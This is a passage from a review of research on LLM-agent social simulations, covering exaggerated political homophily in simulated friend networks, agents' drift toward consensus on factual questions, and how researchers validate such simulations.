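The evidence doesn't settle whether salience is the cause, because an agent that hasn't been told its party has less to sort by, however much weight the model gave to the party statement. The short first version states that the model treats persona statements as instructions, while the later one calls salience a possible explanation. A better test would keep every statement but show the political ones only when a post concerns politics, much as Smallville's program retrieves memories. If agents then followed political opponents at a realistic rate and still gave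 realistic answers about the parties, salience would be the likely cause.

### Choosing friends from a list

Models also sort people by party when they choose friends without reading any posts. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, gave six models 50 personas, each with a gender, age, race, religion and party. In the most realistic method, the model played each person in turn and picked friends after seeing everyone else's description and current friends.

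GPT-3.5 Turbo's networks resembled eight real friendship networks, including networks of students, physicians and prisoners. They had similar density, a similar tendency for friends of friends to be friends, and a similar minority of people with very many friends. They matched the real networks better than classical formulas did, even when the researchers fitted those formulas to the real data.

The political pattern was less realistic because the simulated networks had too few cross-party ties. Chang and colleagues divided the observed share of cross-party ties by the share expected if people ignored party. The ratio was 0.528 for Twitter users who follow politicians, compared with 0.340 for the most realistic simulation method and 0.180 when the model saw only the descriptions of people. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party friendships.

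The isolation index gives a wider range of human figures. It measures how much more contact conservatives have with conservatives than liberals do. The index was 0.530 for the most realistic method, 0.403 on Twitter, 0.303 among people who trust each other and 0.187 among neighbours. Since the prompt asked about friends, the figure for people who trust each other may be the fairest comparison, which makes the exaggeration look larger.

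GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations for its choices mentioned politics 86.7% of the time and religion 43.0%. Such explanations can be unreliable, but party remained the strongest influence even when the attributes were shuffled so that party no longer correlated with race or religion. Adding interests didn't help, because the model generated stereotyped ones, giving an interest in social justice to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Although the models exaggerated political homophily, they seemed to underestimate homophily by race and religion.

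Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found even stronger sorting when agents had only one attribute. Each newcomer to a network saw the attribute and number of connections of 50 members and chose three to connect with. They measured homophily by assortativity, which is 0 when the attribute makes no difference and 1 when all ties are between similar members. Assortativity exceeded 0.95 for political orientation, and with GPT-4o Mini it was close to 1 for almost every attribute. Ties between unlike members were often lopsided. Male newcomers chose women more often than female newcomers chose men, and newcomers without a degree chose graduates more often than graduates chose people without one. The study did not compare these networks with human ones.

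If two parties are the same size, all these measures can be converted to the share of ties that cross party lines:

share = (1 + E-I) / 2 = ratio / 2 = (1 − assortativity) / 2

| Network | Published measure | Ties across party lines |
|---|---|---|
| People who ignore party | | 50% |
| Twitter users who follow politicians | Ratio 0.528 | 26% |
| State legislators on Twitter | Share 21.5% | 21.5% |
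| Chang and colleagues, current friends shown | Ratio 0.340 | 17% |
| Chang and colleagues, descriptions only | Ratio 0.180 | 9% |
| Larooij and Törnberg, full personas | E-I −0.84 | 8% |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Assortativity above 0.95 | Less than 2.5% |

The conversion is approximate, but every simulated network is more divided than the human networks, even though the people in those networks are unusually political.

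Part of the excess may come from the task. People meet at work or as neighbors and may learn each other's politics only later, whereas these models chose from a list that stated everyone's politics and little else. People given the same list might also sort themselves by politics more than they do in life. Alisch and colleagues' agents, which got to know one another by exchanging messages, showed only a slight preference for similar personas.

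### Agents that agree too much

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ten agents exchanged tweets about 15 questions with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A separate model rated the reaction from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The agents' initial opinions were spread evenly over the scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

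When the claim was false, the agents ended at an average of −1.33, with a standard deviation of only 0.60. Even when all ten strongly believed at the start that global warming was a hoax, they ended at −1.3. Each agent had read about ten tweets by then, and few real conspiracy theorists would change their minds so easily.

The drift came mainly from the model's own knowledge overriding the persona, rather than from persuasion. Agents that never interacted but were repeatedly asked for their opinion also moved towards the truth. The drift was weaker when the claim was true. Agents that all started by denying that the planet was warming moved only from −2 to −1.2.

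Chuang and colleagues restored disagreement by instructing the agents to dismiss any information that contradicted their beliefs. The final standard deviation of the agents' opinions rose to 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. Classical models also produce division when their agents have this bias, but here the instruction nearly guarantees the result.

Chuang and colleagues' main experiments and Chang and colleagues' main results both used versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so one model family can produce both too much agreement and too much division. The difference probably comes from the kind of question the model has to answer. Whether the planet is warming has a correct answer, which the model learned in training and which its training as an assistant encourages it to give. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such training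 pushes models toward consensus even without personas. When choosing friends, the model has no correct answer to give, so it relies on the persona, in which party is the most informative detail.

Both errors can occur at once. Suppose real Democrats average 4 on a ten-point attitude scale and real Republicans 6, with a standard deviation of 2 within each party. Many Democrats will score higher than many Republicans. If simulated Democrats average 2 and simulated Republicans 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, members of each party agree too much with one another and the parties hardly overlap. When the party label determines a model's answers, the result is this combination of flattening and the caricature that Cheng and colleagues measured in individual texts.

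### How researchers have checked their simulations

A modeller could produce a divided network by giving agents full personas, or agreement by choosing topics with known answers, so it matters how researchers check their results. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to simulate human behaviour. It is the published version of *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*.

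Fifteen of the 35 studies used only subjective checks, and 22 used them as their main method. In some, experts, crowdworkers or another language model judged whether the behaviour was believable. In others, the researchers argued that the results resembled a known social pattern, such as echo chambers, without comparing any numbers. About half the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence. One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are uncertain.

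Matching a known pattern is weaker evidence of validity for a simulation with language-model agents than for a classical agent-based model. A language model trained on papers about echo chambers may reproduce what they describe, even if the simulated platform would not create echo chambers among people.

Larooij and Törnberg propose that a simulation be checked against human data, on the mechanism or outcome it is about, and over repeated runs. For example, a study of how feeds affect sharing should compare its agents' sharing behaviour with that of people, since realistic wording is little evidence that the sharing is realistic. Most of the studies they reviewed reported only a single run, partly because of cost. They estimate that, at mid-2025 prices, a small simulation with 100 agents would cost $5 per run with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of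 two settings with ten values each, ten times over, takes 1,000 runs.

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2026), which tested ways of imitating users in English and German, adds that researchers should measure realism in the setting for which they fitted the simulation's components. A single match is also not enough, because the persona without lists and party would have looked realistic if judged only by Republican agents' ties.

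### Simulations that explore a mechanism

Some researchers reply that a simulation can explore a mechanism without matching any population, as Schelling's model of segregation does. Larooij and Törnberg built their platform for this purpose. They wanted a minimal environment that produced familiar problems of social media, so they could look for causes and test remedies.

They tried six changes to the platform, including a chronological feed, more posts from the other party and hidden follower counts. Promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts reduced segregation the most, but it raised the share of cross-party ties only from 8% to 13% (an E-I index of −0.84 to −0.74). They concluded that the problems may be built into how social media work.

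This use requires less human data, but the modeller still has to show that the proposed mechanism causes the result. Schelling's rule does not mention segregated neighbourhoods, whereas the personas on the simulated platform specified which party each agent belonged to and whom it hated. In the later paper, which Törnberg co-wrote, editing those sentences while keeping the platform fixed changed segregation far more than any of the six remedies had. The platform may still contribute to segregation, but the original result can't establish that it is the main cause.

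Michailidis and colleagues recommend varying the component that a conclusion is about, publishing the exact persona text, and repeating the experiment with other wordings and models. Their findings held across four models.

Another result from the platform may be more robust. Replacing the standard feed with a chronological one reduced the Gini coefficient of follower numbers from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means that all accounts have the same number of followers and 1 means that one account has them all. The likely mechanism is that the standard feed shows posts that are already popular, which makes them more popular still. This process does not depend on party. Rerunning the comparison without the partisan statements would test whether the effect is independent of them.

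In their review, Larooij and Törnberg also suggest a more modest role for such simulations, as a quick way to try out ideas early in a project. An implausible persona does less harm at that stage, provided that researchers then test the ideas on people.
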